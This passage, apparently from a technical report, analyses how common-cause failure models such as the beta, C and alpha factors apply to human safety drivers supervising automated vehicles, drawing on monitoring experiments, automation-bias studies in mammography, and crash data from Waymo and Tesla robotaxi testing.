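A related objection is that β counts only failures the supervisor was certain to miss. On the hard miles of the two-scene example, the supervisor caught 4 failures in 10, so no failure there was strictly shared. A β of 0.28 reproduces the total for that vehicle and supervisor, but it summarizes the result rather than counting events that anyone could find in a log.

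Rausand, in *Common Cause Failures*, criticises the beta-factor model because it holds the total failure rate fixed, so when engineers remove a shared cause, lowering β turns shared failures into separate ones instead of eliminating them. A later variant, the C-factor model, defines shared failures as a fraction of the separate ones, so removing a shared cause lowers the total. For a supervised vehicle, the right model depends on the remedy. The invented vehicle with β = 0.1 has 19 unprotected failures in a million miles. If the developer gives the supervisor better sunglasses, the automation still fails 100 times and the supervisor misses 10, as the beta-factor model predicts. If the developer keeps the vehicle off the road when the sun is low, the 10 shared failures never happen and the supervisor misses 9 of the other 90, as the C-factor model predicts.

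The model also treats β as a constant, but a supervisor's habits can change within weeks, so a β estimated in the first month of testing may be wrong by the sixth. Hardware betas are less stable than the model suggests, too. Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015), in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, found that some of the oil and gas installations they studied had no common-cause failures in a given type of equipment, while others had an excessive share. They recommend regular reviews of operating experience. A vehicle developer could review its own test experience and re-estimate β after every major software release or change in staffing. This helps with slow changes, but it cannot predict how supervisors will respond to a release they have not yet driven.

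The objection that the checklists suit only hardware is harder to answer. Nine of the 37 questions in IEC 61508 concern diversity, and Ramirez notes that the standard's method treats it as one of the most effective ways to lower β. A person and a computer are about as diverse as two channels can be, so a supervisor would score very well. The score would not reflect that the supervisor watches the automation and may come to trust it. The checklist is also becoming outdated in its own field. Govardhan Rao (2026), in *Towards An Improved β-factor Estimation for Safety-Critical Railway Systems*, analysed past railway incidents and found that most common-cause failures had operational causes, while the standard emphasizes design. In earlier work with two colleagues, she had added 33 questions, partly to cover safety culture.

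A developer could write a similar list of questions for supervisors, such as whether the alarm depends on the software it is supposed to check, how long shifts last, and whether anyone reviews the cabin video. Scoring the answers would be harder, because defensible scores require records of supervisors missing real failures.

Some of the dependence between human and machine falls outside the beta-factor model. Smith and Watson's 1980 definition of common-cause failure, which Rausand and Lundteigen quote and consider perhaps the most comprehensive, excludes cascading failures, such as when a missing warning leads the supervisor to fail too. An analyst can broaden β to include these failures, as the silent-failure calculation above does, or model them separately, but doing both would count them twice.

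The most serious objection is the lack of data for human-machine pairs. Hardware betas can be far off when they rest on judgment. Hauge and colleagues reviewed some 12,000 maintenance notifications from six installations and suggested betas of 11 to 20 percent for equipment to which an earlier handbook had assigned 5 to 7 percent. They concluded that earlier reliability predictions may have been too optimistic. Govardhan Rao, however, thinks the IEC 61508 estimates are often too high, so even the direction of the error seems to depend on the industry and the source of the estimates.

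Their method could work for vehicles, since a developer can log every automation failure and whether the supervisor caught it, but collecting enough failures would be difficult. For shutdown valves alone, Hauge and colleagues had 279 dangerous failures that automatic checks had not detected, 68 of which belonged to common-cause events. The invented vehicle would need to drive about 2.8 million miles to produce 279 failures. Technicians also find many valve failures during routine tests, when nobody needs the valve, whereas a joint failure of the automation and the supervisor is a crash.

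### Separate betas and the alpha factor

Some models give each channel its own beta. Nero (2025), in *An Enhanced Vesely Approach for Common Cause Failure Analysis*, a preprint by an independent researcher, defines a channel's beta as the probability that it fails once a common-cause event has occurred. Given the event, the channels respond independently. For two channels, the probability of a joint failure from this source is therefore

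P(event) × β_A × β_M

An analyst cannot use values from the IEC 61508 table for these betas, because they are not fractions of the supervisor's or the automation's failures. The formula suits a supervisor because a shared cause can make a miss likely without making it certain. It also cannot give more joint failures than automation failures, as long as p_A includes the failures that the event causes.

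For the invented vehicle, the formula is the scene-type calculation in different notation. The event is a hard mile, which has a probability of 0.01. The automation fails on such a mile with probability 0.00505, and the supervisor would miss the failure with probability 0.6. Multiplying the three probabilities gives 0.0000303, the same 30 missed failures in a million miles as before. Estimating a separate beta for each channel therefore requires the same evidence as the scene-type calculation, including how often the automation fails in each condition.

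The alpha-factor model counts events instead of channel failures. The factor α₂ is the fraction of all failure events in which exactly two channels fail. If a pair of detectors has 100 failure events and 5 of them involve both, α₂ is 5 percent. The 100 events contain 105 detector failures, of which 10 are shared, so β is 9.5 percent. *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (2013) explains that the alpha factor is appealing because it separates a component's total failure rate, which is usually well known, from the common-cause fractions, which are usually poorly known. A vehicle developer similarly has a fairly good estimate of p_A and a poor one of c.

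The model treats its components as interchangeable. For the invented vehicle with a c of 0.19, a million miles contain 19 joint failures, 81 caught automation failures and almost 100,000 lapses by the supervisor while the automation was working. That makes α₂ about 0.0002, a value that depends almost entirely on harmless lapses that nobody records. Adding a second operator makes the problem worse, because the model would assign the same probability to a joint failure of the automation and the driver as to a joint failure of the two people.

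Models more elaborate than the beta-factor model were designed mainly for groups of three or more components. *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* compares several of them after setting them all to the same β for any pair, so they differ only for larger groups. With one supervisor and one vehicle, choosing among these models matters much less than finding the right β for the pair.

### Driving architectures without a driver

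Researchers have begun to include common-cause failures in models of automated driving systems. Drago, Bondavalli and colleagues (2026), in *Model-based dependability assessment of fault-tolerant architectures for autonomous driving systems*, compare four designs for a Level 4 vehicle on a highway. In one, three complete driving channels vote on what to do. The other three divide the work among a subsystem that drives, one that checks it and one that can stop the vehicle.

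Each complex subsystem fails at a rate of 1 in 100,000 hours. In the baseline, common-cause failures make up 12.5 percent of that rate, which is close to THERP's moderate dependence. The researchers also try values from 5 to 20 percent. A common cause may disable some or all of the subsystems, whereas in a strict beta-factor model it disables all of them. Simple parts, such as vote-counting units, fail only independently.

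Reducing the common-cause share made the designs stop working sooner. Rausand criticised this effect, which occurs because the total failure rate stays fixed, so fewer shared failures mean more separate ones. For example, a simplified vehicle that stops when any of its three subsystems fails runs for about 38,000 hours on average if common-cause failures make up 20 percent of the failure rate, and about 34,000 hours if they make up 5 percent. This measure of lifetime counts safe stops as well as dangerous failures, so a longer life does not mean a safer vehicle. Changing the common-cause share barely affected the proportion of vehicles that ended in a safe state, or the ranking of the designs by how long they lasted.

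Drago and colleagues say that their failure rates and percentages are preliminary estimates, partly agreed with an industry working group, and that they have not checked the results against real vehicles. Their comparison between designs is therefore more useful than any single number.

The model includes no human, because a Level 4 vehicle must operate without human supervision. In one design, however, a subsystem labeled as a Level 2 system drives, and monitoring software takes the supervisor's place. The software compares each planned path with its own picture of the surroundings and can wrongly approve a dangerous one, much as a human supervisor can miss a hazard. An analyst could not simply replace the software with a person, because the model does not allow for repairs. A monitoring system that fails stays failed, but a supervisor who glances at a phone may be watching the road again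 two seconds later.

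## What happens to the supervisor's reliability as the automation improves?

THERP's dependence levels and the beta factor estimate how much more often a supervisor misses once the automation has failed, but not how c changes as the automation improves. At moderate dependence, the invented supervisor's c is 0.229 whether the automation fails every 10,000 miles or every million, and a fixed beta also gives a constant c. Both models therefore predict that halving the automation's failure rate will halve the number of unprotected failures. That prediction is wrong if people watch a machine less carefully when they seldom have to intervene.

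A large c and a changing c are separate problems. One supervisor's c might stay at four times p_M through every software release, while another's might equal p_M this year and double next year.

### Five regions of supervision

Koopman and Osyk made the changing c central to their safety argument for road testing. They set three conditions for a credible argument. The supervisor must be alert enough to respond in time, must handle the failures adequately, and must face a pattern of failures that a person can supervise effectively. The last condition concerns the automation, so a developer cannot meet it just by hiring better drivers. It also doesn't simply call for fewer failures, because Koopman and Osyk expect supervisors to become less reliable as failures become rarer. They divide the range into five regions:

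| Dangerous failures | What Koopman and Osyk expect |
|---|---|
| Constant | The vehicle tries to leave the road every few seconds, and nobody should be testing it in public |
| Moderately frequent | The supervisor stays alert because the next failure is probably seconds or minutes away; the main risks are poor responses and eventual fatigue |
| Infrequent | The supervisor loses focus and responds late or wrongly |
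| Very infrequent, with most failures detected by the automation | Even a rather disengaged supervisor may cope, given enough warning |
| Almost none | The supervisor is there in case the developer is wrong about the automation, and is hard to evaluate |

Testing on public roads is most dangerous when the automation is moderately reliable, because failures are still common enough to cause many crashes but too rare to keep the supervisor attentive. In the more pessimistic of two scenarios that Koopman and Osyk sketch, a test vehicle at this stage is less safe than an ordinary car with a human driver.

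The curves illustrate the argument with invented performance data, so a developer cannot use them to find the failure rate at which a real supervisor's attention begins to decline.

### When better automation makes a worse vehicle

To allow for a changing c, write it as a function of the automation's failure probability, c(p_A). The probability of an unprotected failure on a given mile is then

P(A and M) = p_A × c(p_A)

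Suppose a software update divides p_A by k, while c rises from c₁ to c₂. The update backfires, meaning that unprotected failures become more frequent, if

c₂/c₁ > k

In words, c has to grow by a larger factor than the failure rate shrinks. If c is a smooth function of p_A with slope c′, the condition is c + p_A × c′ < 0, where c′ is negative because c rises as p_A falls.

The next table gives the invented vehicle an equally invented history, from an early prototype to a mature product.

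| Miles between automation failures | c | Unprotected failures in a million miles |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.001 | 100 |
| 100 | 0.03 | 300 |
| 1,000 | 0.2 | 200 |
| 10,000 | 0.4 | 40 |
| 100,000 | 0.6 | 6 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Between the first row and the third, the automation's failure rate falls by a factor of 100 and c rises by a factor of 200, so the probability of an unprotected failure doubles, from 0.0001 to 0.0002 per mile. After the third row, c keeps rising, but more slowly than the failure rate falls, so the vehicle becomes safer with each step.

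Leaving aside wrong interventions, the crash rate cannot exceed p_A, because c is at most 1. An update therefore cannot raise the crash rate if k is greater than 1/c₁. For a supervisor who misses 1 failure in 10 before the update, any improvement of more than tenfold is enough, even if the supervisor then stops watching altogether. For one who misses 1 in 1,000, the improvement must be more than a thousandfold.

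Better automation can also reduce unprotected failures by less than expected. If the automation in the hypothetical example failed a tenth as often but c rose from 0.1 to 0.4, unprotected failures would fall from 10 to 4 per million miles. A developer who assumed a constant c would expect 1. Checking that assumption would also take ten times as many miles, because automation failures would be rarer.

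Supervisors probably judge the automation task by task rather than by a single overall failure rate. In *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety*, Koopman expects drivers to learn which tasks a car does badly and relax about the rest. He compares a feature that stops at half of all stop signs with one that stops at 999 in a row and then drives through the next. If drivers using the poor feature run 1 in 2,000 of the signs it ignores, they run 1 sign in 4,000 overall. The good feature fails at 1 sign in 1,000, so it leads to more run signs if its drivers miss more than a quarter of those failures. Koopman doubts that anyone would be ready to brake quickly at the thousandth sign.

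Harmless mistakes, such as an odd hesitation or a clumsy turn, may also remind the supervisor that the automation is fallible. If a developer removed these mistakes but not the dangerous failures, p_A would stay the same and any rise in c would make the vehicle less safe, even though it would seem better to passengers. If c rose from 0.1 to 0.3, for example, 10 unprotected failures per million miles would become 30.

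### Updates that leave harder failures behind

Fixing mainly the failures that supervisors catch raises c, even if supervisors don't lose interest. But such fixes alone cannot cause a backfire, which requires a less capable supervisor or failures that the old software did not produce.

Retraining a neural network can introduce new failures by changing the vehicle's behavior in situations that nobody meant to alter. In *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) looked for this effect in a simulated car driven by a neural network. A separate automatic monitor used laser sensors to detect obstacles and trigger emergency braking. The researchers saved the network at successive stages of training and ran each version through the same trips without the monitor. They then replayed the trips and let the monitor brake during the last two seconds before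 each crash. The share of crashes that it prevented, which they call its coverage, corresponds to 1 − c.

Further training could make the network safer while lowering the monitor's coverage, and could even make the whole car less safe. The monitor could not become bored or trusting, so the cause was the hazards that the network created. Terrosi and colleagues stopped training while the network was still immature, and their monitor was not a person, so the result shows that this can happen, but not how often it happens on real roads. This possibility means that a developer cannot measure the monitor's coverage once and reuse the figure for each new version of the network.

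### Experiments that varied the automation's reliability

Most of the experiments that bear directly on c(p_A) are decades old and used simulated cockpits instead of cars. In *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) asked 24 adults to keep a moving target centered with a joystick and manage fuel levels while software watched four gauges for faults. Sixteen faults occurred every 10 minutes. The software always caught 14 of them for one group, leaving 2 for the participant, and always caught 9 for another, leaving 7. For a third group, it alternated between the two levels every 10 minutes. The software's failures were silent. When it missed a fault, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had 10 seconds to notice the fault.

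Participants whose automation alternated in reliability soon caught more than 80 percent of the faults left to them. Those whose automation had constant reliability did significantly worse from the second 10-minute block to the end of the two-hour experiment. The researchers had predicted this, reasoning that people who see unchanging performance form an opinion of the machine early and stop questioning it.

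The comparison closest to Koopman and Osyk's curve is between the two constant groups, whose software missed 2 and 7 faults per block. But Parasuraman and colleagues were surprised to find no significant difference in detection between them. Each group was small, so the study could have missed a moderate difference. Still, the more reliable software failed 3.5 times less often, so c would have had to grow by more than a factor of 3.5 for the improvement to backfire. The result also suggests that c depends on the pattern of failures as well as their frequency, so writing it as a function of p_A alone is a simplification.

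Later experiments did find that the level of reliability itself has an effect. Singh, Tiwari and Singh tested 120 non-pilots at three levels of reliability and found that high, constant reliability made them worse at detecting malfunctions. Bailey (2004), in *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity*, reported that realistic levels of reliability severely impaired monitoring, and that people monitoring highly reliable systems kept getting worse with experience. Both findings fit the direction of the hypothetical curve, but neither establishes that the curve is steep enough for better automation to backfire.

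All of these laboratory systems were much less reliable than a modern vehicle. Even the better system in the 1992 experiment failed every 5 minutes on average. The invented vehicle, with 400 hours between failures, fails about 5,000 times less often.

Researchers have tried to approximate rare failures by staging just one. In *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (1996), more participants caught the failure when it occurred in the first 10 minutes of a half-hour session than when it occurred in the last 10. This was true for a simple monitoring task and for a complex one done alongside other work, but participants who did only the complex task caught the failure equally often in both periods.

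Whether the supervisor has other work to do seems to matter a great deal. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, added an experiment in which watching the gauges was the only task. Detection was very efficient, and the software's reliability made no difference. This is encouraging for safety drivers, who also have only one official task, but they bring their own distractions and watch for much longer than two hours. The evidence for ordinary drivers is mixed. *Reliable and transparent in-vehicle agents lead to higher behavioral trust*, a study of automated driving, describes earlier results on reliability and takeover performance as inconclusive.

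The rarity of hazards may cause people to miss them even without automation. In *Taking prevalence effects on the road*, Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe (2022) showed people brief views of road scenes and found that they often missed hazards when hazards were rare. Later experiments in *Highly dangerous road hazards are not immune from the low prevalence effect* found the same pattern at every level of danger, though the effect was much smaller when participants received no feedback on their answers. Part of the effect could be caution about false alarms, since someone who expects no hazard may need stronger evidence before reporting one. In a car, that caution would raise c but might also prevent some wrong interventions.

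### Can a developer keep c from rising?

Koopman and Osyk treat the decline as avoidable and argue that developers should supervise more rigorously as the automation moves from immature to moderately mature, when it is tempting to relax. Uber did the opposite when it removed the second operator from its test vehicles. Measures such as training, shorter shifts and attention monitoring would be useful even if they only slowed the rise in c. Suppose the invented automation becomes ten times better while c climbs from 0.1 to 0.8. Unprotected failures would fall only from 10 to 8 per million miles. If c were held to 0.3, they would fall to 3.

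The laboratory evidence on training is discouraging. *Multi-Task Performance in Computer-Aided Systems* (Singh, Singh and colleagues, 2008), a review of cockpit experiments, reports that doubling manual practice from 30 to 60 minutes did not make people better at noticing automation failures, and neither did telling them how well they were doing. But participants only practiced the tasks in general, so these experiments did not test the kind of training a safety driver gets by rehearsing particular failures on a closed course.

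Temporarily returning the monitoring task to people worked better. One experiment in the review used software that caught a constant 87.5 percent of faults. Halfway through the second session, some participants monitored the gauges without it for 10 minutes. They had been no better than the others before this manual period, but they detected more automation failures afterward. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, found an improvement both when the manual period came at a fixed time and when poor performance triggered it. The equivalent in a test vehicle would be to have the safety driver take the wheel periodically. Sessions of an hour or two can't show whether the benefit would last through months of uneventful driving.

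Attention can decline quickly enough to justify short shifts. Rice University's *Warning* (2019) describes a study in which drivers often failed to spot hazards that an automated vehicle had missed, and did worse the longer they rode. According to Electronics360, the 60 participants spent 40 minutes in a simulator, and their accuracy fell by 7 to 21 percent. Uber's four-hour limit, adopted after the Tempe crash, is six times as long as that drive. Shorter shifts can prevent some of the decline within a day, but they don't remove the trust a supervisor may have built up over months of watching the automation drive well.

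Attention monitoring could respond to both kinds of decline because it measures the person's current behavior, whatever the cause. Gerling Konrad and colleagues classified attention as low on 10 of their 25 laps and suggested that a vehicle could respond by warning the driver or reducing its automated functions. Their method compares laps with one another, so it shows which were less attentive but not how much attention is enough. They also staged no automation failures. To find out whether such a system lowers c, a developer would have to compare how often supervisors miss the same failures with and without it, after the automation has driven well for long enough to make them complacent.

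## What do experiments and road data show about the size of the dependence?

Measuring c directly would require recording the outcomes of many automation failures, real or staged, each happening to a supervisor who did not expect it. A person who has just saved a car from one failure watches for the next, so a researcher can properly surprise each participant only once, and 300 observations require about 300 people. Ideally, each participant would first watch the automation drive well for weeks, but most researchers have had to settle for an hour or so in a simulator or on a test track.

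Some experiments have also used supervisors who expected a failure. In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026), every automated drive contained a silent failure that would end in a collision with a motorcycle, and the researchers told participants beforehand that they would need to intervene. *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* repeated silent steering failures many times for each driver to model how response times vary with the severity of the failure. Both designs suit their purposes, but a miss rate from either would describe a supervisor who expects failures. In a simulator study of 75 drivers, Louw (2016) found that people changed where they looked as critical events recurred, so their later responses are a poor guide to their first.

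### Silent failures on a test track and in simulators

Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018), in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, gave drivers something closer to a real surprise. In two of their test-track experiments, 76 people supervised a Volvo for 30 minutes as it followed another car at up to 43 miles an hour. The car in front then swerved out of the lane, revealing a garbage bag or a stationary dummy car about 200 feet ahead, three seconds away. The Volvo neither braked nor gave a warning. The researchers had told everyone that the automation had such limits and that the driver must intervene, but 21 of the 76 (28 percent) hit the object. The 95 percent confidence interval for c is about 19 to 39 percent.

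Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021) studied the video for *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* and found that all but one of the 76 drivers kept their eyes on the road for the last two seconds. A third of those who crashed never touched the steering wheel, and about half never steered. Drivers who were required to keep their hands on the wheel did not crash less often (9 of 30, compared with 12 of the 46 without that rule). A camera that checks gaze direction would have flagged almost none of the drivers who crashed, at least in those final seconds.

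Trust separated the two groups much better. All 21 crashes occurred among the 46 people who reported high trust that the automation would handle the object, and none among the other 30. People with high and low trust showed surprise at about the same time, typically some 7.5 seconds before reaching the object, which had been briefly visible earlier. But the high-trust drivers steered only 1.1 seconds before reaching it, compared with 1.9 seconds for the others. The high-trust drivers seem to have seen the object and waited for the car to handle it. Participants reported their trust after the event, so crashing may have influenced some of the answers. If the difference is real, c was nearly one-half for high-trust supervisors and close to zero for the rest, so the average of 28 percent does not describe either group.

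Two simulator experiments tested other kinds of failure. In *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction* (2023), Paula, Bauder and colleagues exposed 32 people to a car that drifted out of its lane in a curve and to one that braked for no reason. In *From Awareness to Intent* (2026), Wang, He and colleagues presented each of 48 drivers with six hazards that the car did not react to, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind an advertising board.

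| Failure | People | Warning | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object revealed three seconds ahead | 76 | None | 28% hit it |
| Drift into the oncoming lane in a curve | 32 | Only after crossing the center line | 100% left their lane |
| Braking for no reason | 32 | None needed, since the braking is obvious | 78% did not override it |
| Hazard ignored by the car | 48 | None, but drivers had practiced one such failure | No takeover in 15% of events |

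The share of misses ranges from 15 to 100 percent, and much of the spread probably comes from differences between the failures. Paula and colleagues modeled the curve on road tests of two production cars, and drivers whose hands were off the wheel first had to put them back. Leaving the lane does not always cause a crash, so the 100 percent figure overstates c if the oncoming lane is often empty. The false braking required an unusual response, pressing the accelerator. Half the participants had received the kind of explanation found in a car's manual, but most participants still failed. A closed-course test limited to hazards that require braking or swerving would not show how drivers respond to false braking.

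The 15 percent in the last row is probably too low for an unsuspecting supervisor. Wang and colleagues' drivers had experienced a silent failure in practice and then experienced six more in a single drive. Any sufficiently large movement of the wheel or brake also counted as a successful takeover, even if it came too late to prevent a collision, and the average takeover left only 1.1 seconds to spare. But people may be slower to act in a simulator than on a road because they are not in danger.

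Takeovers were significantly less likely at night and when something initially hid the hazard. A camera is also likely to do badly in those conditions, so the result supports a positive covariance between the two channels. The result covers only the human channel, because the experimenters chose when the car would fail.

Wang and colleagues mainly tested windshield displays that showed what the car had detected, where it planned to go, or both. During a silent failure, an attentive driver could notice that the display had not drawn a box around a pedestrian. The displays had no significant direct effect on takeovers, but a further analysis suggested that they helped indirectly by improving drivers' awareness of the situation. Showing the planned path also increased trust, which may not be a benefit, because higher trust was associated with crashing on the Volvo test track.

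FAAC's *Exploring Driver Disengagement During AV/ADAS Operation* describes a harsher test, in which a simulated car steered into oncoming traffic at about 30 miles an hour, giving the driver 2.2 seconds to respond. In the experimental group, 53 percent crashed. FAAC sells simulators, so its account deserves less weight than the research papers, but the crash rate is plausible given how little time drivers had.

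### Warnings, reaction times and trust

*The Impact of Trust in Automation on Safety Outcomes* (Correa-Jullian, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by a group at the University of California, Los Angeles. To measure the value of a warning, the group staged the same failure with and without one and counted the crashes. Volunteers supervised a simulated car that began to follow the vehicle in front too closely. Each person drove four times, with and without a visual warning and in light and heavy traffic. Of 72 volunteers, 50 produced usable sessions.

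The published results concern trust, and the group has left crash rates and reaction times to later work. On a seven-point scale, participants rated their trust at 4.7 after drives with a warning and 3.9 after drives without one. The share who said they would feel safe in an automated vehicle fell from 74 percent before the experiment to 28 percent afterward. If a few failures can reduce trust that much, a participant's fourth failure tests a much warier supervisor than the first did. Varying the order of the drives between participants keeps the comparison between conditions fair, but the later failures are still less surprising.

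*How Can I Trust You?*, an experiment with 40 drivers, also examines trust and reliance. Much of the remaining research measures how long people take to take over from automation. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles on these takeovers, mostly after a request to take over. They cite an analysis of 520 cases in which the average takeover time was 2.72 seconds overall, with study averages ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

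Two groups of drivers can have the same average response time but different values of c. Suppose that every driver in a group of ten needs 2.7 seconds, while in a second group nine drivers need 2 seconds and one needs 9. Both groups average 2.7 seconds, but if a failure allows 5 seconds to respond, only the driver who needs 9 seconds misses it, so the miss rate is 1 in 10 in the second group and zero in the first. Liang and colleagues note that real response times are skewed like those in the second group, with a minority of drivers taking far longer than the average.

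Liang and colleagues also cite 1,143 takeovers reported by four vehicle manufacturers, in which test drivers responded in 1.14 seconds on average. These responses were fast, but the data include only cases in which the driver took over, so they don't show how often supervisors missed a failure.

Warnings in production cars can also come too late to help, as the one in Tempe did. According to *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios*, one car issued its takeover request an average of 0.56 seconds before it left the lane, and another did so 0.47 seconds before. In the road tests by Paula and colleagues, the takeover message appeared only after the car had crossed the center line. An analyst who sorts failures into silent and alerted ones should classify all of these as silent.

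### When the machine is right, wrong or absent

The driving experiments give rough values of c for particular failures but no p_M to compare them with. Research on breast-cancer screening provides both. *Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) tested the kind of film-marking software that Strigini's group had modeled. Twenty readers used it to examine films from 60 women, 30 of whom had cancer. The researchers had deliberately chosen difficult films, so the software marked the right place for only 10 of the 30 cancers. It marked only other places for 11 and nothing for 9.

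The readers did so badly that the researchers wondered whether the software had misled them or the films were just hard. To find out, they asked 19 other readers to examine the same films without the software. The table shows the share of decisions in which a reader missed the cancer.

| What the software did | Cancers | Readers using the software | Readers without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked the cancer | 10 | 19% | 10% |
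| Marked only other places | 11 | 47% | 34% |
| Marked nothing | 9 | 79% | 54% |

The last column shows how hard the films were for readers who never saw the software's marks. These readers missed 10 percent of the cancers that the software found and 43 percent of those it missed (averaged over the other two rows), because cancers that were hard for the software were also hard for people. Readers who saw the marks missed 61 percent of the cancers that the software missed, and the extra 18 percentage points are probably due to the software's influence. All 20 readers with software missed the same two cancers. Of the 19 other readers, 6 caught one of these and 4 caught the other.

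These numbers allow a rough estimate of the dependence. The software missed about 30 percent of cancers in an earlier clinical trial. At that rate, a reader working alone would miss

0.7 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.43 = 0.20

of all cancers, which corresponds to p_M. The conditional miss probability, c, is 0.61, about three times as high. In THERP's equation this requires a weight of 0.52, slightly above high dependence. Shared difficulty without any influence would have given a c of 0.43, or about twice p_M. The value of c rests on 400 decisions in which the software was wrong, a much firmer base than the one or two joint errors behind each of the estimates from the nuclear simulator.

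Six experienced readers later reviewed the films, knowing where the cancers were, and the researchers concluded that six of the cancers probably could not be seen at all. Excluding those cancers, readers using the software still missed 67 percent of the unmarked cancers, compared with 46 percent for those working alone. A greater weakness is that the researchers thought of the second group only after seeing the first group's results, so they could not assign readers to the two at random. The groups had similar experience and qualifications, but some of the difference between them could have existed from the start.

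The earlier trial, with 50 readers and 180 cases, found no significant effect of the software on how many cancers readers caught. It included only about 16 cancers that the software had missed, too few to show much about how readers perform when the software fails.

All the readers in the first group had used the software in that trial and knew it as a sensitive tool. Nobody told them that it would do much worse on the new films, and some did not notice. In this they resembled a supervisor who has watched a vehicle drive well for weeks. But a supervisor may have only two seconds to respond, while a reader has no deadline. A failing vehicle may also alert its supervisor by lurching, which an unmarked film cannot do. And half the women in the test had cancer, an even higher share than in the trials that worried Strigini's group. The threefold ratio therefore should not be applied to cars, though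 the automation bias seems likely to carry over.

An equivalent comparison for driving would have people meet the same hazard while supervising and while driving by hand. Paula and colleagues review studies that made this comparison for reaction time. In one, a gust of wind pushed the car toward the oncoming lane, and people took an average of 1.27 seconds to begin steering when supervising and 0.69 seconds when driving.

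### Takeovers replayed in simulation

When a supervisor on a public road catches a failure, there is no crash to count, so analysts have to estimate what would have happened without the takeover. Waymo did this by simulation in a 2020 report on 6.1 million miles of automated driving around Phoenix, Arizona, nearly all with a safety driver at the wheel, as it had in its analysis of the 2018 motorcycle crash. The report lists 18 collisions and minor contacts that happened and another 29 that, according to the simulations, the safety drivers prevented.

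Estimating c requires judging which contacts a competent supervisor could have prevented by taking over, because only those count as misses. Nearly all of the 47 events involved a mistake or traffic violation by another road user, and a supervisor can do nothing when another car hits theirs from behind at a red light. Counting all 18 contacts as misses would give a c of 18/47, or 0.38. If only 3 were preventable, c would be 3/32, or about 0.09.

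The replays also make it possible to exclude unnecessary takeovers, which are common. Suppose that safety drivers take over 1,000 times, that 90 of those takeovers prevent a crash, and that 10 other failures end in a crash. The true c is 10/100, or 0.1. Counting every takeover as a successful catch would give 10/1,010, or about 0.01, which underestimates c by a factor of about ten.

A simulation has to be very accurate to avoid a milder version of this mistake. If it wrongly predicted a crash for 5 percent of the 910 unnecessary takeovers, it would add about 45 false catches and lower the estimate of c from 0.1 to 0.07. Such errors are likely in close cases, because the simulation relies on an assumption about how the other driver would have reacted. A developer also has a mixed interest in the result, since more predicted crashes make the safety drivers look better and the automation look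 worse.

### Crash reports from cars with a monitor aboard

Since June 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report certain crashes of vehicles with driving automation. *Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation (Human Factors Concerns for L2-L5)* (Espeland, 2026), an agency presentation, covers crashes in which Level 4 or 5 automation was on at some point in the preceding 30 seconds. This window helps in studying supervisors because it includes crashes in which the person took over too late. Espeland makes no claims about safety, and the data cannot be used to estimate c because they leave out the crashes that supervisors prevented.

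Tesla's robotaxi service in Austin shows how little we can learn from crashes alone. The service began in June 2025 with about a dozen cars, each with a human safety monitor. About eight months later, it had reported 14 crashes, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla's Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026). Grzelewski (2026), in *Elon Musk's biggest bet hits a pothole*, estimates one crash per 57,000 miles, based on roughly 800,000 paid miles. Electrek (2026) argued that the monitors were presumably preventing further crashes, so the automation alone must have a higher crash rate than the one reported. This reasoning is sound, but we can't tell from the reports how much higher that rate would be.

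*Tesla Robotaxi Austin Safety Record*, a blog post by the vendor Basenor, counts 17 incidents up to March 2026, all with a monitor present, and holds the automation at least partly at fault in 6. The source is weak, but if those 6 were automation failures that the monitors missed, c is 6 divided by the total number of automation failures, both missed and caught. It would be 0.5 if the monitors caught another 6, 0.1 if they caught 54, and 0.01 if they caught 594. The public record is equally consistent with all three values.

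Even the number of crashes is uncertain. A 2026 letter from Senator Markey's office says that Tesla's automatic reporting for Full Self-Driving in privately owned cars receives no data if a crash destroys the car's communications equipment. If so, the most severe misses are the most likely to be absent from the data. TechSpot also reported that Tesla's filings on its robotaxis gave far less detail than those of other companies, which makes it hard for outsiders to decide who was at fault.

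Crashes per mile also change for reasons unrelated to the supervisor. According to *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, from the analyst's newsletter Motorhead (2026), federal reports from November 2026 show that crashes with supervised Full Self-Driving have grown faster than miles driven. Over about a year, the share of those miles driven off highways rose from 36 to 42 percent. That shift could explain the increase, because city streets are harder for the software and perhaps for the driver. Driver complacency could also explain it, and the crash reports are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

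In some of the reported crashes, a human was driving. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*, describes a Tesla filing formally classified as a collision under a remote operator. Such crashes may belong under w, the probability that the supervisor causes a crash, and counting them as misses would inflate c.

Comparing cars with and without a monitor looks more promising. If the same software drove the same roads both ways, the crash rate would be p_A without a monitor and about p_A × c with one, ignoring wrong interventions. Dividing the second rate by the first would give c without the need to count catches. For the invented vehicle in the two-scene example, the rates would be 100 crashes per million miles without a monitor and 35 with one, so c would be 0.35.

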